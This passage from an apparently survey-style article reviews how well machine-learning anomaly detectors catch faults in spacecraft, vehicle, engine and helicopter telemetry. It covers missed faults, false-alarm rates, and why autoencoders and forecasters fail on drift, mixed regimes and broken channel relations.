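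A detector limited to six channels also cannot find a fault that affects only the others. On the six-channel subset, pruned Telemanom found 25 anomalies, or 45% of the 55 in the test half of Mission 1 across all 58 channels. Every algorithm trained on all channels detected event 153, an anomaly that lasted about 15 hours, but none trained on the six did.

False alarms return when the detectors use all channels. On Mission 1, the best precision for anomalies alone was 0.032, again from pruned Telemanom, which had a recall of 0.909. On Mission 2, no method accurately identified all nine anomalies. Both versions of Telemanom had a recall of 1.000, but their precision was 0.001, about one correct alarm in a thousand. The other methods' recall ranged from 0.167 to 0.833. These recall figures are all multiples of one-sixth, so they may cover only six of the nine anomalies.

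Adding channels raises the number of false alarms even if the detector is equally good on each one. If every channel has the same chance *p* of a false alarm in a given period, and the channels err independently, the chance of at least one false alarm among *N* channels is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

If each channel has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and channels are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 0.6% with six channels, 5.6% with 58 and 63% with 1,000. Real channels are not independent. When the team counted false alarms for random groups of channels, the number grew roughly with the logarithm of the group's size. For small groups, this is slower than independence would predict, probably because false alarms on related channels often coincide.

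The subsets contain different events from the full sets, so their scores are not directly comparable. The team therefore also took networks trained on all channels and tested them on the subsets' events. Training on all channels instead of only the subset lowered Pruned Telemanom's F0.5 from 0.786 to 0.054 on the six Mission 1 channels and from 0.842 to 0.312 on the eleven Mission 2 channels. DC-VAE's results showed no consistent pattern.

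### Detectors small enough to run on board

Most detectors run on the ground, where telemetry from a deep-space mission may arrive hours late. A detector on the spacecraft could respond immediately, but the onboard computer may have only a few megabytes of memory to spare. Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey (2026), in *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices*, tested three kinds of network on the six-channel subset of Mission 1, then searched for much smaller versions of each. The first forecasts the signal and uses Telemanom's method to set a threshold on the error. The second classifies each window of data as normal or anomalous, and the third does the same after converting the window into an image.

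| Detector | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | Working memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting, original | 0.998 | 0.723 | 0.927 | 2,043 KB |
| Forecasting, shrunk | 0.999 | 0.616 | 0.888 | 59 KB |
| Classifier, original | 0.953 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 1,606 KB |
| Classifier, shrunk | 0.911 | 0.169 | 0.485 | 122 KB |
| Image classifier, original | 0.502 | 0.431 | 0.486 | 8,193 KB |
| Image classifier, shrunk | 0.991 | 0.323 | 0.701 | 1,024 KB |

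A typical computer for a CubeSat, a small standardised satellite, has 16 MB of memory, and the shrunk forecaster needs 0.36% of it. It raises almost no false alarms, but it misses 38% of events, compared with 28% for the original. The classifier lost more than half of its recall when shrunk. Oddly, the image classifier improved, and its precision rose from 0.50 to 0.99. This jump suggests that the scores depend heavily on the particular network and threshold, so small differences between them mean little.

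The closest comparison is with pruned Telemanom's 0.786 in the ESA benchmark, which used the same six channels and also counted rare nominal events as targets. The tests were similar, but Goetze and colleagues scored more leniently, merging events less than 60 seconds apart and allowing some tolerance for early alarms. Some of the forecaster's apparent advantage may come from this scoring, and some from finding more of the rare nominal events.

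The memory figures are profiler estimates and exclude the thresholding step, which needs extra computation. Such a detector can run in orbit, though. Some of the ESA benchmark's developers had already run Telemanom in real time on a few channels aboard OPS-SAT, an ESA satellite built for experiments.

### The Kaggle challenge

ESA's benchmark also led to a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants had labelled data from Mission 1, and Kaggle scored their detectors on a hidden test set. During the contest they could check their scores on 35% of the test set, and the remaining 65% decided the final ranking.

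The entry described in *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (Allegrini and Pompei, 2026) came first on the visible part, with an F0.5 of 0.931, and third on the rest, with 0.853. It learns directly from the labelled events. It cuts each channel into short segments, summarises each with statistics such as its mean and variance, and measures how closely the segment resembles short patterns taken from known anomalies. Sets of decision trees then estimate the probability of an anomaly on each channel, and a final model combines the channels.

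Allegrini and Pompei's F0.5 of 0.853 requires a precision of at least 0.82 and a recall of at least 0.54. The best detector in the ESA benchmark scored 0.061 on the full set of Mission 1 channels, but the two results are not directly comparable. The benchmark's detectors learned little or nothing from the labels and mostly ran with default settings, whereas Allegrini and Pompei trained on the labels, optimised their models for F0.5 and used a different test set. Labels probably explain part of the gap, since the supervised networks of Nguyen and colleagues, when given all the channels of one spacecraft, also beat methods that use no labels.

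The scores were also unstable. One variant, which used longer segments and decision trees for the final step, scored 0.587 on the visible part of the test set and 0.243 on the hidden part. Another scored 0.900 on the hidden part, better than the entry, but the contestants had no reason to prefer it at the time because it had scored lower on the visible part.

The contest, like the benchmark's main scores, counted rare nominal events as targets. The result therefore does not show how many real faults the entry found, or how many of the detections scored as correct an engineer would have considered false alarms.

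## How often do they err in vehicles, aircraft and industrial machines?

Engineers can deliberately introduce a fault into a car engine on a test bench, which they can't do to a satellite in orbit. Because they know when the fault began, they can count both missed faults and false alarms. Tests on vehicles and helicopters in service involve real faults, but only a few, and researchers seldom measure how often the detector raises an alarm on a healthy machine.

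### An electric powertrain on a test bench

Mercedes-Benz runs electric-car motors and batteries on a test bench for long periods to simulate wear. The bench takes them through standard speed profiles, called drive cycles, that last 5 to 30 minutes. Engineers inspect the recordings by eye, usually days later, and don't have time to look at all of them. *TeVAE* (Correia, Goos and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector meant to check each run before the next one starts.

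TeVAE is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a probability distribution instead of fixed numbers. It takes in 13 channels, such as speed, torque, current and temperature, in 128-second windows. For each reading it outputs an expected value and a spread, and the anomaly score is high when the actual reading is improbable under that prediction. The detector flags a run if the score exceeds the threshold at any moment.

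The team trained TeVAE on 2,785 unlabelled runs of one powertrain, about 512 hours of driving, and tested it on 698 normal runs and 47 faulty ones. They had no labelled faults, so they asked the bench engineers for realistic ones and staged four types:

- In 16 runs the bench had the wrong wheel diameter in its settings, which made the vehicle speed wrong.
- In 15 runs a battery simulator replaced the real battery.
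- In 8 runs the car's regenerative braking was off.
- In 8 runs the motor and its electronics had too little cooling.

Only the last type resembles a failing part. The other 39 runs contain wrong settings or wrong equipment, and the published recall covers all four types together. The faults are still not obvious, because battery voltage, temperature and charge vary a lot between healthy runs, depending on how much the battery has just been used. In one example with the wrong wheel diameter, these harmless differences are much easier to see than the error in speed.

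Correia and colleagues report in their abstract that TeVAE detects 65% of anomalies and that 6% of its alarms are false. The precision of 0.94 in the results works out at about 31 faults found and two false alarms, so only about 0.3% of normal runs raised an alarm. If 6% of normal runs had raised one, there would have been about 42 false alarms.

These results can't be relied on, because the team chose the network's size and the threshold using the labelled test runs. The threshold that could be used in practice is the highest score on the fifth of the training data that the team held back from fitting. They wanted a high threshold because each false alarm can stop the bench. With this threshold and the default network, precision was 0.92 and recall 0.57, which means the detector found about 27 faults, missed 20 and raised two false alarms. Six other variational autoencoders, tested in the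 same way, found between 25% and 44% of the faults.

The usable threshold also depends on the amount of training data. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from published rates averaged over three training runs.

| Training data | Runs | Faults found, of 47 | False alarms, in 698 normal runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 | 39 | 320 |
| 8 hours | 44 | 38 | 110 |
| 64 hours | 348 | 31 | 10 |
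| 512 hours | 2,785 | 27 | 2 |

The detector missed more faults when it had more data, because its alarm threshold depended on the highest score in the available runs. With only a few runs, that score was low, and the detector flagged nearly half of all normal runs along with most of the faulty ones. More runs raised the threshold. The network itself learned little after the first eight hours. With the best possible threshold, its F1 was 0.74 after eight hours of data and 0.72 after 512.

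About 6% of the test runs are faulty. The team chose that share to match public datasets and estimates that the real share is much lower. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the formula in the first section gives a precision of about 63% if one run in 100 is faulty, and about 15% if one in 1,000 is. A bench engineer would still have few alarms to check, since there were only two false alarms in 698 runs.

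### Faults injected into a petrol engine

LiU-ICE is a public benchmark from Linköping University in Sweden, based on a four-cylinder engine from Volvo Cars. *A fault diagnosis benchmark of technical systems with incomplete data* (Jung, Frisk and colleagues, 2025) describes it and compares six detectors that teams entered in a 2024 competition.

The engine follows a standard driving cycle of about half an hour while a computer records ten signals 20 times a second. About two minutes in, the researchers introduce one of four faults, which lasts until the end. Three of the faults multiply a sensor's reading by a factor between 0.80 and 1.15. Two of these sensors measure air pressure and the third measures air flow. The engine's control unit acts on the distorted readings, so a sensor fault can change how the engine runs. For the fourth fault, the researchers create a real leak in the intake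 manifold by opening a valve with a 4 or 6 mm orifice.

For training, teams had one fault-free recording and seven with faults, about four hours in all. Jung and colleagues then ran each detector on 17 other recordings, one of them fault-free. The rates below are shares of time, so a detection rate of 80% means the detector was in alarm for 80% of the time a fault was present. The last column shows how often the detector ranked the true fault first after detecting something.

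| Entry | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | True fault ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 87.3% | 50.1% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 83.1% | 85.5% |
| 3 | 41.6% | 84.5% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 97.2% | 68.0% |
| 5 | 69.5% | 87.4% | 37.2% |
| 6 | 63.8% | 78.6% | 42.3% |

Entries 1 and 5 have almost the same detection rate, but entry 5 raised false alarms about nine times as often. Entry 4 shows that missed faults and false alarms can both be low on this engine. It was also the only entry that detected small faults about as well as large ones.

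The false-alarm rates are based on little fault-free data. Only the first two minutes of each of the 16 faulty recordings are fault-free, about half an hour in total. All six detectors did well on the fault-free recording, so most of the false alarms must have come in those opening minutes. In one team's own evaluation, which included the training data, the detector raised an alarm throughout one fault-free recording and raised none in another. Jung and colleagues think this was probably because air pressure and temperature differed between recordings.

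All of these recordings used the same driving cycle, which the organisers changed for the 2025 competition on the same engine. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues describe the winning entry, from Vanderbilt University, in *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships*. The entry uses an autoencoder trained on two fault-free recordings. It raises the alarm only when 80% of the last seven seconds look faulty, then keeps it on until the recording ends.

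On the 23 faulty recordings supplied by the organisers, the detector was in alarm for 87% of the faulty time and raised no false alarms. It eventually detected all 23 faults, so the other 13% was delay before the alarm. Most of the distorted sensors triggered the alarm quickly, but the 4 mm leak triggered it only in the last 14% of its recording. The team had tuned the detector on 16 of the 23 recordings, and the healthy stretches total only about 46 minutes.

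The organisers then scored the entry on hidden recordings of city driving. These contained the same sensor faults, but no leaks.

| Hidden recordings | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 91.3% | – |
| Intercooler pressure sensor | 39.3% | 100% |
| Intake manifold pressure sensor | 38.8% | 100% |
| Air flow sensor | 73.1% | 100% |
| Average given by the team | 52.6% | 100% |

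The perfect detection rate means little, because a detector that is already in alarm when the fault begins cannot miss it. Coursey and colleagues say that achieving it meant more false alarms, possibly too many for real use. Since their rule never switches an alarm off, the 91.3% could come from one early false alarm in each drive. That would annoy an operator less than a stream of alarms, but the detector would be useless for the rest of the drive.

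The entry still won, with 71.2% against 60.5% for the runner-up. The competition score averages the detection rate, the probability given to the correct fault, and one minus the false-alarm rate, so an entry can lose at most a third of the marks for false alarms.

A change of machine can worsen a detector's performance as much as a change of driving cycle. The Siemens classifier for electric motors, described in the first section, did little better than chance on a second motor. Much of the public data from industrial plants records attacks on water testbeds, not worn or broken parts, so it is little help in judging how common this problem is.

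### Real faults in vehicles

Moon and colleagues studied faults that developed during ordinary use in ground vehicles that are seldom driven. Eight of the vehicles had engine faults that ended in a repair. For each one, an expert used the maintenance history to divide the data into a baseline period, assumed to be healthy, and a fault window leading up to the repair. The team trained a separate autoencoder on each vehicle's baseline. In their earlier procedure, the detector raised an alarm when the average reconstruction error in the fault window exceeded its highest value in the baseline.

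The table gives the warning time in hours of engine running. For the new procedure, the table uses the score that worked best on each vehicle.

| Vehicle | Fault | Warning, earlier procedure | Warning, new procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| E01 | Cooling fault | 33.6 h | 29.7 h |
| E02 | Cooling fault | missed | 125.7 h |
| E03 | Thermostat failure | 30.2 h | 25.9 h |
| E04 | Fuel injector defect | 21.0 h | 121.7 h |
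| E05 | Fuel injector defect | missed | 44.8 h |
| E06 | Coolant leak | 213.5 h | 207.6 h |
| E07 | Coolant leak | missed | missed |
| E08 | Coolant leak | missed | 12.4 h, unconvincing |

The earlier procedure detected four of the eight faults. Its results could differ between vehicles with the same kind of fault. It detected one coolant leak more than 200 engine hours before the repair but missed the other two.

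The new procedure keeps the autoencoder but scores its errors differently. Moon and colleagues tried seven ways of turning a run of errors into a score, such as how much the errors vary or how improbable they are given the baseline. They also required the score to stay high or keep returning to a high level before it counts as a detection. An isolated spike in the baseline therefore no longer forces the threshold up, so they could lower it until the baseline was only just free of alarms. In E02, one such spike had kept the threshold too high to detect the fault. The team credits the detection rule and the lower threshold with most of the improvement.

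The new procedure raises the number of detected faults to six, or seven with E08, whose score barely exceeded the baseline. This count is probably optimistic, because the team tried seven scores over five lengths of time, 35 combinations in all, and the best one differed from vehicle to vehicle. A mechanic would have to choose a combination before knowing about the fault. For E02, only two combinations detected anything, and the team found one of those unconvincing.

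The study also cannot show how often the detector raises false alarms. The threshold is set so that the baseline produces none, and every vehicle in the test went on to have a fault. Any alarm in the fault window therefore counts as a detection, even an unrelated one. A test on vehicles that stayed healthy would have shown how often the detector raises an alarm when there is no fault.

The team also built a classifier to identify the type of fault from the reconstruction errors. They trained it on one vehicle for each of three faults (low coolant, a damaged fuel injector and a transmission leak) and tested it on a second vehicle for each. By majority vote over 200 successive points, it was right 77%, 92% and 96% of the time, respectively. But in further checks, it did well on only half of the other vehicles with transmission leaks. When the team trained the autoencoders for 5, 10 or 20 more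 rounds, which should hardly matter, the classifier failed on at least one of the resulting versions. The team got some classifiers to withstand the extra training, but these still did not work consistently on other vehicles.

### Helicopter gearboxes and tail rotors

North Sea helicopter operators have used health and usage monitoring systems (HUMS) to monitor vibration since the early 1990s. Sensors record the vibration of gearboxes, shafts and rotors, and software reduces the recordings to indicators, many of which it compares with fixed thresholds. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) believes these systems contributed significantly to a fall in accidents caused by technical failures. But the thresholds missed some developing defects, so in 2004 the CAA commissioned GE Aviation to build learned models, working with Bristow Helicopters' Super Puma fleet.

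GE's models describe normal data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clusters (a Gaussian mixture). Each new measurement gets a fitness score, which falls as the data look less normal. The software converts the score to a probability of anomaly so that one threshold can be used for every component. Data from helicopters in service contain undetected faults, so an extra step removes clusters that do not appear to represent normal behaviour.

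The CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) covers the work on gearboxes and other parts of the drive system, including a six-month trial on Bristow's fleet and a later second trial. Bristow's data went to a GE server every day. The CAA judged the system "both effective and practical", and the industry body Oil & Gas UK decided to adopt it for North Sea helicopters with enough working life left. The manufacturer AgustaWestland licensed it for one of its models. These decisions show that the people who paid for and used the trials found the alarms worth having, but they do not measure how often the alarms were right.

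The CAA's *The Application of Advanced Anomaly Detection to Tail Rotor HUMS Data* (2012) compares alerts from GE's models, run on vibration data from Bristow's Super Puma helicopters, with the maintenance records. A model of the vibration that occurs once per turn of the tail rotor produced 30 alerts. Mechanics worked on the tail rotor within 30 days of 13 of those alerts, including six within ten days. A similar model of gearbox vibration produced 44 alerts, 24 of them followed by maintenance within 30 days, including 17 within ten days.

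So between 45% and 57% of the alerts had no matching maintenance. Some of those may have been real faults that nobody found. But Bristow's mechanics worked on these tail rotors often, so some of the matches are probably coincidences. The two models had only two alerts in common, and neither alert was followed by maintenance. The vibration also didn't show what was wrong, since similar faults in the records showed up at different frequencies.

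GE also applied the models to data from three helicopters whose tail rotors had failed or cracked, and the models responded in all three cases:

- On a Canadian military Bell 412, a tail rotor blade failed. An alert could have come on the flight before a refuelling stop, after which the helicopter made its last flight.
- On a Super Puma, an arm of the part that adjusts the angle of the tail rotor blades broke on the second flight of the day. An alert could have come after the first.
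- On another Super Puma, in 1995, a part that holds one of the tail rotor blades cracked. The existing system had raised an alert, but the inspection that followed did not find the crack.

In the first two cases, the vibration rose at frequencies for which engineers had set no threshold, which is the weakness of fixed limits described in the first section. A model that combined several frequencies detected both, but the warnings would have been very late. Operators download the data when the helicopter returns to base, so somebody would have had to read the result between two flights on the same day. The CAA concluded that a tail rotor detector would need to show its alerts on board after each landing. In the third case, the alarm was correct but did not help because the inspection missed the fault.

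An earlier GE study examined two main rotor failures, a broken blade on one helicopter and a cracked hub part on another. It found no trace of either in the recorded data, so no detector could have found them from the same measurements.

Faulty sensors and wiring were the biggest false-alarm problem. GE believed that the most extreme anomalies in its accident analysis came from the monitoring equipment and not the helicopters. It also ranked 51 tail rotor installations on Canadian Bell 412s by their lowest fitness score. The helicopter that had lost its blade came fifth when the models used vibration along the rotor's axis, and eighth when they used vibration across it. Of the four low scores ahead of it in the first ranking, two looked like the result of sensor repairs and two like genuine trends, but GE could not check because it had no maintenance records for these helicopters.

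### The counts side by side

The table includes two results from the previous section for comparison. Its rows can't be ranked against each other because some tests count faults and alarms while others measure the share of time in alarm. The tests with injected faults measured both missed faults and false alarms, but none of their faults arose in use. Among the tests on real faults, only the spacecraft ones counted false alarms, and NASA's covered only channels that had a fault.

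| System | Faults in the test | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeVAE, electric powertrain | 47 staged runs | about 20 | about 2 in 698 normal runs |
| Six LiU-ICE entries, 2024 | 16 injected | 2.8–21.4% of faulty time | 0–69.5% of healthy time |
| Coursey and colleagues, supplied data | 23 injected | none, but 13% of faulty time | none in about 46 minutes |
| Coursey and colleagues, city driving | injected sensor faults | none | 52.6% of healthy time |
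| Moon and colleagues, earlier procedure | 8 real | 4 | not measured |
| Moon and colleagues, new procedure | 8 real | 2, counting the unconvincing one | not measured |
| GE models, tail rotor failures | 3 real | none, but two warnings came one flight ahead | not measured |
| Main rotor failures | 2 real | 2, with no trace in the data | not measured |
| GE tail rotor model, Bristow fleet | unknown | unknown | up to 17 of 30 alerts |
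| Telemanom, NASA spacecraft | 105 real | 21 | 12 |
| Pruned Telemanom, ESA Mission 1, all channels | 55 real | 5 | up to about 1,500 |

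## Why do they miss faults, above all complex ones?

A reconstruction detector misses a fault when its network rebuilds the faulty data accurately. Training only on normal data does little to prevent this, because it lowers the error on normal data but does not constrain the error on anything else. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) describes the same problem outside telemetry, in detectors that search background data for rare signals. Forecasting detectors have a similar weakness, since a fault that develops smoothly is easy to predict from the last few readings.

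### Perfect reconstruction far from the data

Bouman and Heskes (2025) proved in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* that an autoencoder can perfectly reproduce data arbitrarily far from its training set. The proof covers linear autoencoders, whose layers only multiply and add. After training, the network replaces each input with the nearest point on a flat surface through the training data (a line if the narrow middle layer has one unit, a plane if it has two). The reconstruction error depends only on the input's distance from this surface. Because the surface has no edges, a point on it has zero error however far it is from any normal reading.

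Suppose that in normal operation a machine's two channels, *x* and *y*, always have the same value, which stays between 0 and 10. An autoencoder with one hidden unit learns the line *x* = *y*. It replaces both readings with their average, so the error (the mean of the two squared differences) is ((*x* − *y*)/2)².

| Reading (*x*, *y*) | Rebuilt as | Error |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5), normal | (5, 5) | 0 |
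| (2, 8), each channel in range | (5, 5) | 9 |
| (100, 100), ten times the normal maximum | (100, 100) | 0 |

The detector catches the mismatch in the second row, which limit checks would miss. It gives the third row the best possible score, although the simplest limit check would flag it. This is a good reason to keep limit checks alongside a learned detector.

Most autoencoders in use are nonlinear, and many use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. Beyond the edge of the training data, these units stop switching on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one. Bouman and Heskes trained small ReLU networks on artificial two-channel data and found regions well outside the data where the error was almost zero. In one case, the error there was lower than in much of the area the normal data occupied. Sigmoid units, whose output levels off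 for large inputs, largely avoided this problem, but they are harder to train in deep networks.

The same thing happened with images. Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s, compressing each image to two numbers. They then searched for pairs of numbers with a low error. One pair produced an image that did not look like any of the three digits, yet its error was 0.014. The lowest error on any real training image was 8.47.

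Bouman and Heskes found this image by searching for it, so the experiment doesn't show how often a real fault would fall in such a region. The regions appeared with only some choices of digits and some random starting points, and sometimes they vanished after one round of training and came back after the next. An engineer who has only normal data therefore can't tell whether a particular network will fail. Bouman and Heskes recommend that engineers search a trained network for abnormal inputs it rebuilds well before they rely on it. This search was easy with two numbers, but a larger network would need an optimisation method.

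### Mixtures of normal states

An autoencoder can also rebuild data that lie between two kinds of normal operation. When Bouman and Heskes trained ReLU and sigmoid networks on two separate clusters of points, both had low error in an area between the clusters. A network trained on handwritten 0s and 1s had an error of 0.022 on an image that mixed the two digits, compared with at least 1.61 on real images of the digits.

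Machines have several operating regimes, and a linear autoencoder can miss faults that combine them. Suppose that in one regime a pump runs at varying speed with the heater off, and in another the heater runs at varying power with the pump off. A linear autoencoder needs two hidden units to reproduce both regimes, but with two units it reproduces every combination of pump speed and heater power, so it would miss a fault that switches both on together. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that a linear network that reproduces several flat groups of normal data must also reproduce all sums of points from those groups.

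A non-linear network can learn the separate groups, but ordinary training does not teach it to exclude the space between them. Yamaç and colleagues therefore add corrupted copies of normal data during training and penalise the network for reproducing the corruption. Their guarantee holds only near the kinds of corruption used in training, and they tested the method on images and heart recordings, not machine telemetry. Making the network smaller is also risky, because it may then rebuild normal data badly and raise false alarms.

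Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Modeling Normal Is All You Need*, tested for this problem on WADI, the water distribution testbed. They made 1,000 artificial windows, each the average of two normal windows from different regimes, and compared their reconstruction errors with those of real normal windows. A randomly chosen artificial window had a higher error than a randomly chosen real one only 8% of the time (an AUROC of 0.08, where guessing would give 0.5). The result comes from one trained network, and averaging also smooths out noise, which may by itself make a window easier to reconstruct.

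### Broken relations between channels

Kotowski and colleagues note that a detector must examine two channels together over a suitable length of time to find event 644, the ESA anomaly in which both channels looked normal but drifted apart. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists five classes of broken relation between channels (global, contextual, trend, shape and seasonal), any of which can leave the individual channels looking normal.

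A detector that takes in all channels at once may still miss such a fault. *CLOSURE* (Xu, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a sensor that drifts along a smooth curve. The network reconstructs the curve accurately, even though the sensor no longer follows the channels it normally tracks. The paper's detector therefore adds a second test, which predicts each channel only from the others. If one channel changes and the rest do not, its prediction stays the same, so the whole change shows up as error.

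This test also misses some faults. In the two-channel example, a model that predicts *y* from *x* would still accept (100, 100). Xu and colleagues also rescale each channel within each window, which removes a constant offset that lasts the whole window. They then divide the error at the window's last reading by the window's average error. A long-lasting departure raises both errors, which partly cancels its effect, so the test is most sensitive at the moment a relation breaks.

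The SWaT scores in the second section suggested that public benchmarks are a poor test of such methods, and the anomalies in those benchmarks show why. Pinet, Cumin and colleagues (2026), in *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate*, examined 373 labelled anomalies, each at least ten readings long, from eight datasets including SWaT, WADI, SMAP and MSL. They counted a channel as deviating on its own if any reading was more than three standard deviations from the channel's mean over the previous 300 normal readings. They counted a relation as broken if the correlation between two channels changed by more than 0.1. No anomaly broke a relation without at least one channel also deviating on its own.

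The result also holds under a much stricter test than one unusual reading. In the median anomaly, at least one channel was more than ten standard deviations from its recent mean 87% of the time on SWaT and 95% of the time on WADI.

To test detectors only on relations between channels, Pinet and colleagues generated nine channels of sine waves that shared the same random noise. They made anomalies by reversing the noise on some channels or by shifting some channels in time. Both changes leave each channel's distribution of values the same. Detectors that handle one channel at a time had an average AUROC between 0.47 and 0.60, close to guessing. A linear autoencoder given all nine channels averaged 0.97 on the time shifts and 0.84 on the reversed noise, though it did well on the reversed noise only when its hidden layer was large enough. CATCH, a recent neural network designed to model relations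 between channels, averaged 0.77 on the time shifts and 0.66 on the reversed noise. Even a simple model can find broken relations in clean artificial data, but real machines are noisier and change operating regime.

### Faults that depend on commands or history

Some telemetry looks normal but is wrong given the commands the machine received. In ESA's Mission 2, anomaly 618 came directly before event 609, and the two look similar in the telemetry. Only event 609 followed a command, so engineers count it as harmless. Four classes of event in Mission 1 have the same ambiguity. A detector without the command record can't tell such cases apart, so if it learns to ignore the harmless one, it will miss the fault.

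A missing reaction is even harder to detect, because the channels carry on as before when the spacecraft doesn't respond to a command. Kotowski and colleagues say that some commands are critical for finding anomalies of this kind, but there are too many commands to use them all easily. By default, their benchmark supplies only the highest-priority ones, which are 11 of 698 in Mission 1 and 4 of 123 in Mission 2. The five statistical methods do not use commands at all. Event 55, a brief event that the benchmark's developers list as hard to spot, followed a command outside the highest-priority group.

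Whether a reading is normal can also depend on the machine's recent past. A hot motor is normal after an hour of heavy load but may be a sign of trouble after an hour of idling. Apartsin and Aperstein assume that industrial data has this dependence on history, but their detector works on windows of 60 readings and cannot use anything earlier. They add that the attacks in SWaT, WADI and HAI are all detectable within a single window, so tests on these datasets reveal little about how well detectors find faults that depend on history.

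### Slow drift

Forecasting detectors have particular trouble with slow changes. Event 155 in Mission 1, which was harmless, lasted 11 days and changed the signal so slowly that annotators found its start hard to place. Telemanom forecasts from 250 readings, which cover about two hours at this mission's usual sampling rate. The signal moves very little in that time, so the forecast follows the drift and the error stays small.

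Checking other channels sometimes helps. Kotowski and colleagues found event 155 hard to see in the benchmark's six-channel subset but easier to see in several channels outside it. A detector that compares windows with a fixed period in the past can also do better, as with the failing XMM-Newton thermostat in the first section, provided the training set excludes the drifting data.

### Faults that hide other faults

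Event 55 occurred during event 155 and lasted only a moment. A detector already in alarm for event 155 could not have raised a separate alarm for event 55. Event-wise scoring would count one long alarm as detecting both. These two events were harmless, but a real fault could go unnoticed for the same reason.

A failed sensor can also hide a failed component. Balaban, Saxena and colleagues, in *Modeling, Detection, and Disambiguation of Sensor Faults for Aerospace Applications*, describe how the bond between a temperature sensor and a surface can degrade, making the sensor read colder than the surface. A part could then overheat while its temperature channel looks normal. A sensor stuck at a normal value would hide any later fault that should change its reading.

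Healthy channels can also hide a fault if the detector averages the error over all channels. Apartsin and Aperstein point out that most faults affect only one part of a plant. Suppose three of WADI's 123 channels have ten times their usual error and the rest are normal. The average error rises by only 22%, which could easily be within normal variation.

It is unclear how often faults hide one another in practice. The powertrain and engine tests in the previous section used one fault per recording, so they did not cover combinations of faults.

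### Sensor faults that look like component faults

Balaban and colleagues, working at NASA with the manufacturer Moog, studied an actuator in which a motor turns a screw to move a rod. In separate tests, they jammed the screw's ball bearings and machined a flaw into its surface. Both faults increase friction, which raises the temperature reading. A temperature sensor with a constant offset, or bias, can raise the reading by the same amount. Vibration helps tell these cases apart because the jam and the flaw change it, but a biased temperature sensor does not.

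A small neural network was trained on light loads to distinguish a healthy actuator, the two mechanical faults and four sensor faults, then tested on loads about twice as heavy. Over all faults combined, false alarms stayed within about 5% and missed faults within about 4%. The network was weaker at identifying faults after detecting them. It detected but could not identify up to 16% of slow sensor drifts, up to 18% of small sensor biases, and up to 29% of faults in which the sensor multiplied the true value by a number close to one.

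These rates probably overstate how well the method works, because the sensor faults were simulated changes to recorded data and the network had seen examples of every fault during training. A detector trained only on normal data has no such examples and gives a single score, so an engineer has to work out whether the sensor or the component has failed. In the helicopter work in the previous section, sensors and wiring were the largest source of false alarms. Engineers used to such alarms may blame the sensor when a component is failing.

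### A test on difficult faults

The July 2026 study by Apartsin and Aperstein measures how well detectors perform when no single channel reveals the fault. It uses SWaT (51 channels), WADI (123 channels) and HAI, an industrial control testbed with 59 channels and linked boiler, turbine and water processes. HAI's faults are also staged attacks.

They cut the recordings into overlapping windows of 60 readings and summarised each channel by six numbers, such as its mean, spread and range. They then classed each attack window as easy or difficult, using the channel whose mean in that window was furthest from normal, measured in standard deviations. The window was easy if this distance was greater than in 99% of the normal training windows, and difficult otherwise.

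Their own detector, LatAD, scores windows by probability instead of relying mainly on reconstruction. An autoencoder compresses each window to 10 to 16 numbers, which give its position *z* in the latent space, and sorts the windows into clusters that represent operating regimes. The main part of the score is −log *p*(*z*), where *p* is the density of normal training windows around *z*, so the score is high where normal windows are rare. LatAD also measures the distance to the nearest regime, to avoid penalising rare but normal regimes. The full version repeats the calculation for groups of 3 to 25 related channels so that healthy channels do not mask a local fault.

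The table shows AUROC on difficult windows, averaged over five training runs for the learned detectors. USAD and TranAD are deep networks that score windows by reconstruction error. The linear predictor estimates each channel from the others.

| Detector | WADI (19 windows) | HAI (167 windows) | SWaT (38 windows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule that defines the split | 0.307 | 0.340 | 0.943 |
| Linear predictor | 0.392 | 0.586 | 0.959 |
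| Isolation forest | 0.677 | 0.627 | 0.853 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.425 | 0.757 | 0.939 |
| USAD | 0.305 | 0.477 | 0.867 |
| TranAD | 0.325 | 0.444 | 0.867 |
| LatAD, all channels together | 0.690 | 0.811 | 0.960 |
| LatAD, by group of channels | 0.796 | 0.849 | 0.969 |

On WADI and HAI, USAD and TranAD scored between 0.30 and 0.48, so they usually rated a difficult attack window as more normal than a normal one. LatAD reached 0.849 on HAI, 0.09 above the plain autoencoder, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.046 to 0.160 for the difference. Its lead over the isolation forest on WADI is less certain, because the interval runs from −0.005 to 0.257.

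Reconstruction error sometimes works. The plain autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.757 on HAI, and both deep detectors scored 0.867 on SWaT. But the SWaT windows classed as difficult are not very hard, since the simple rule still scores 0.943, and all 38 come from a single attack.

The data split probably also explains part of the collapse. By definition, difficult attack windows have no large deviations in their channel means, but the normal windows used for comparison can have them. Any detector whose score mostly follows the largest deviation will therefore rate many normal windows as more suspicious than the attacks. This is why the simple rule scores 0.307 on WADI, and USAD and TranAD score almost the same.

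Apartsin and Aperstein also tried a stricter split, in which a window is difficult only if none of the six numbers is unusual on any channel. On the 110 difficult windows this left in HAI, LatAD's AUROC fell to 0.675, compared with 0.622 for the linear predictor and 0.604 for the autoencoder. On WADI, the isolation forest scored slightly higher than LatAD, 0.710 to 0.697. So LatAD's advantage is much smaller on faults that simple checks of a single channel cannot find.

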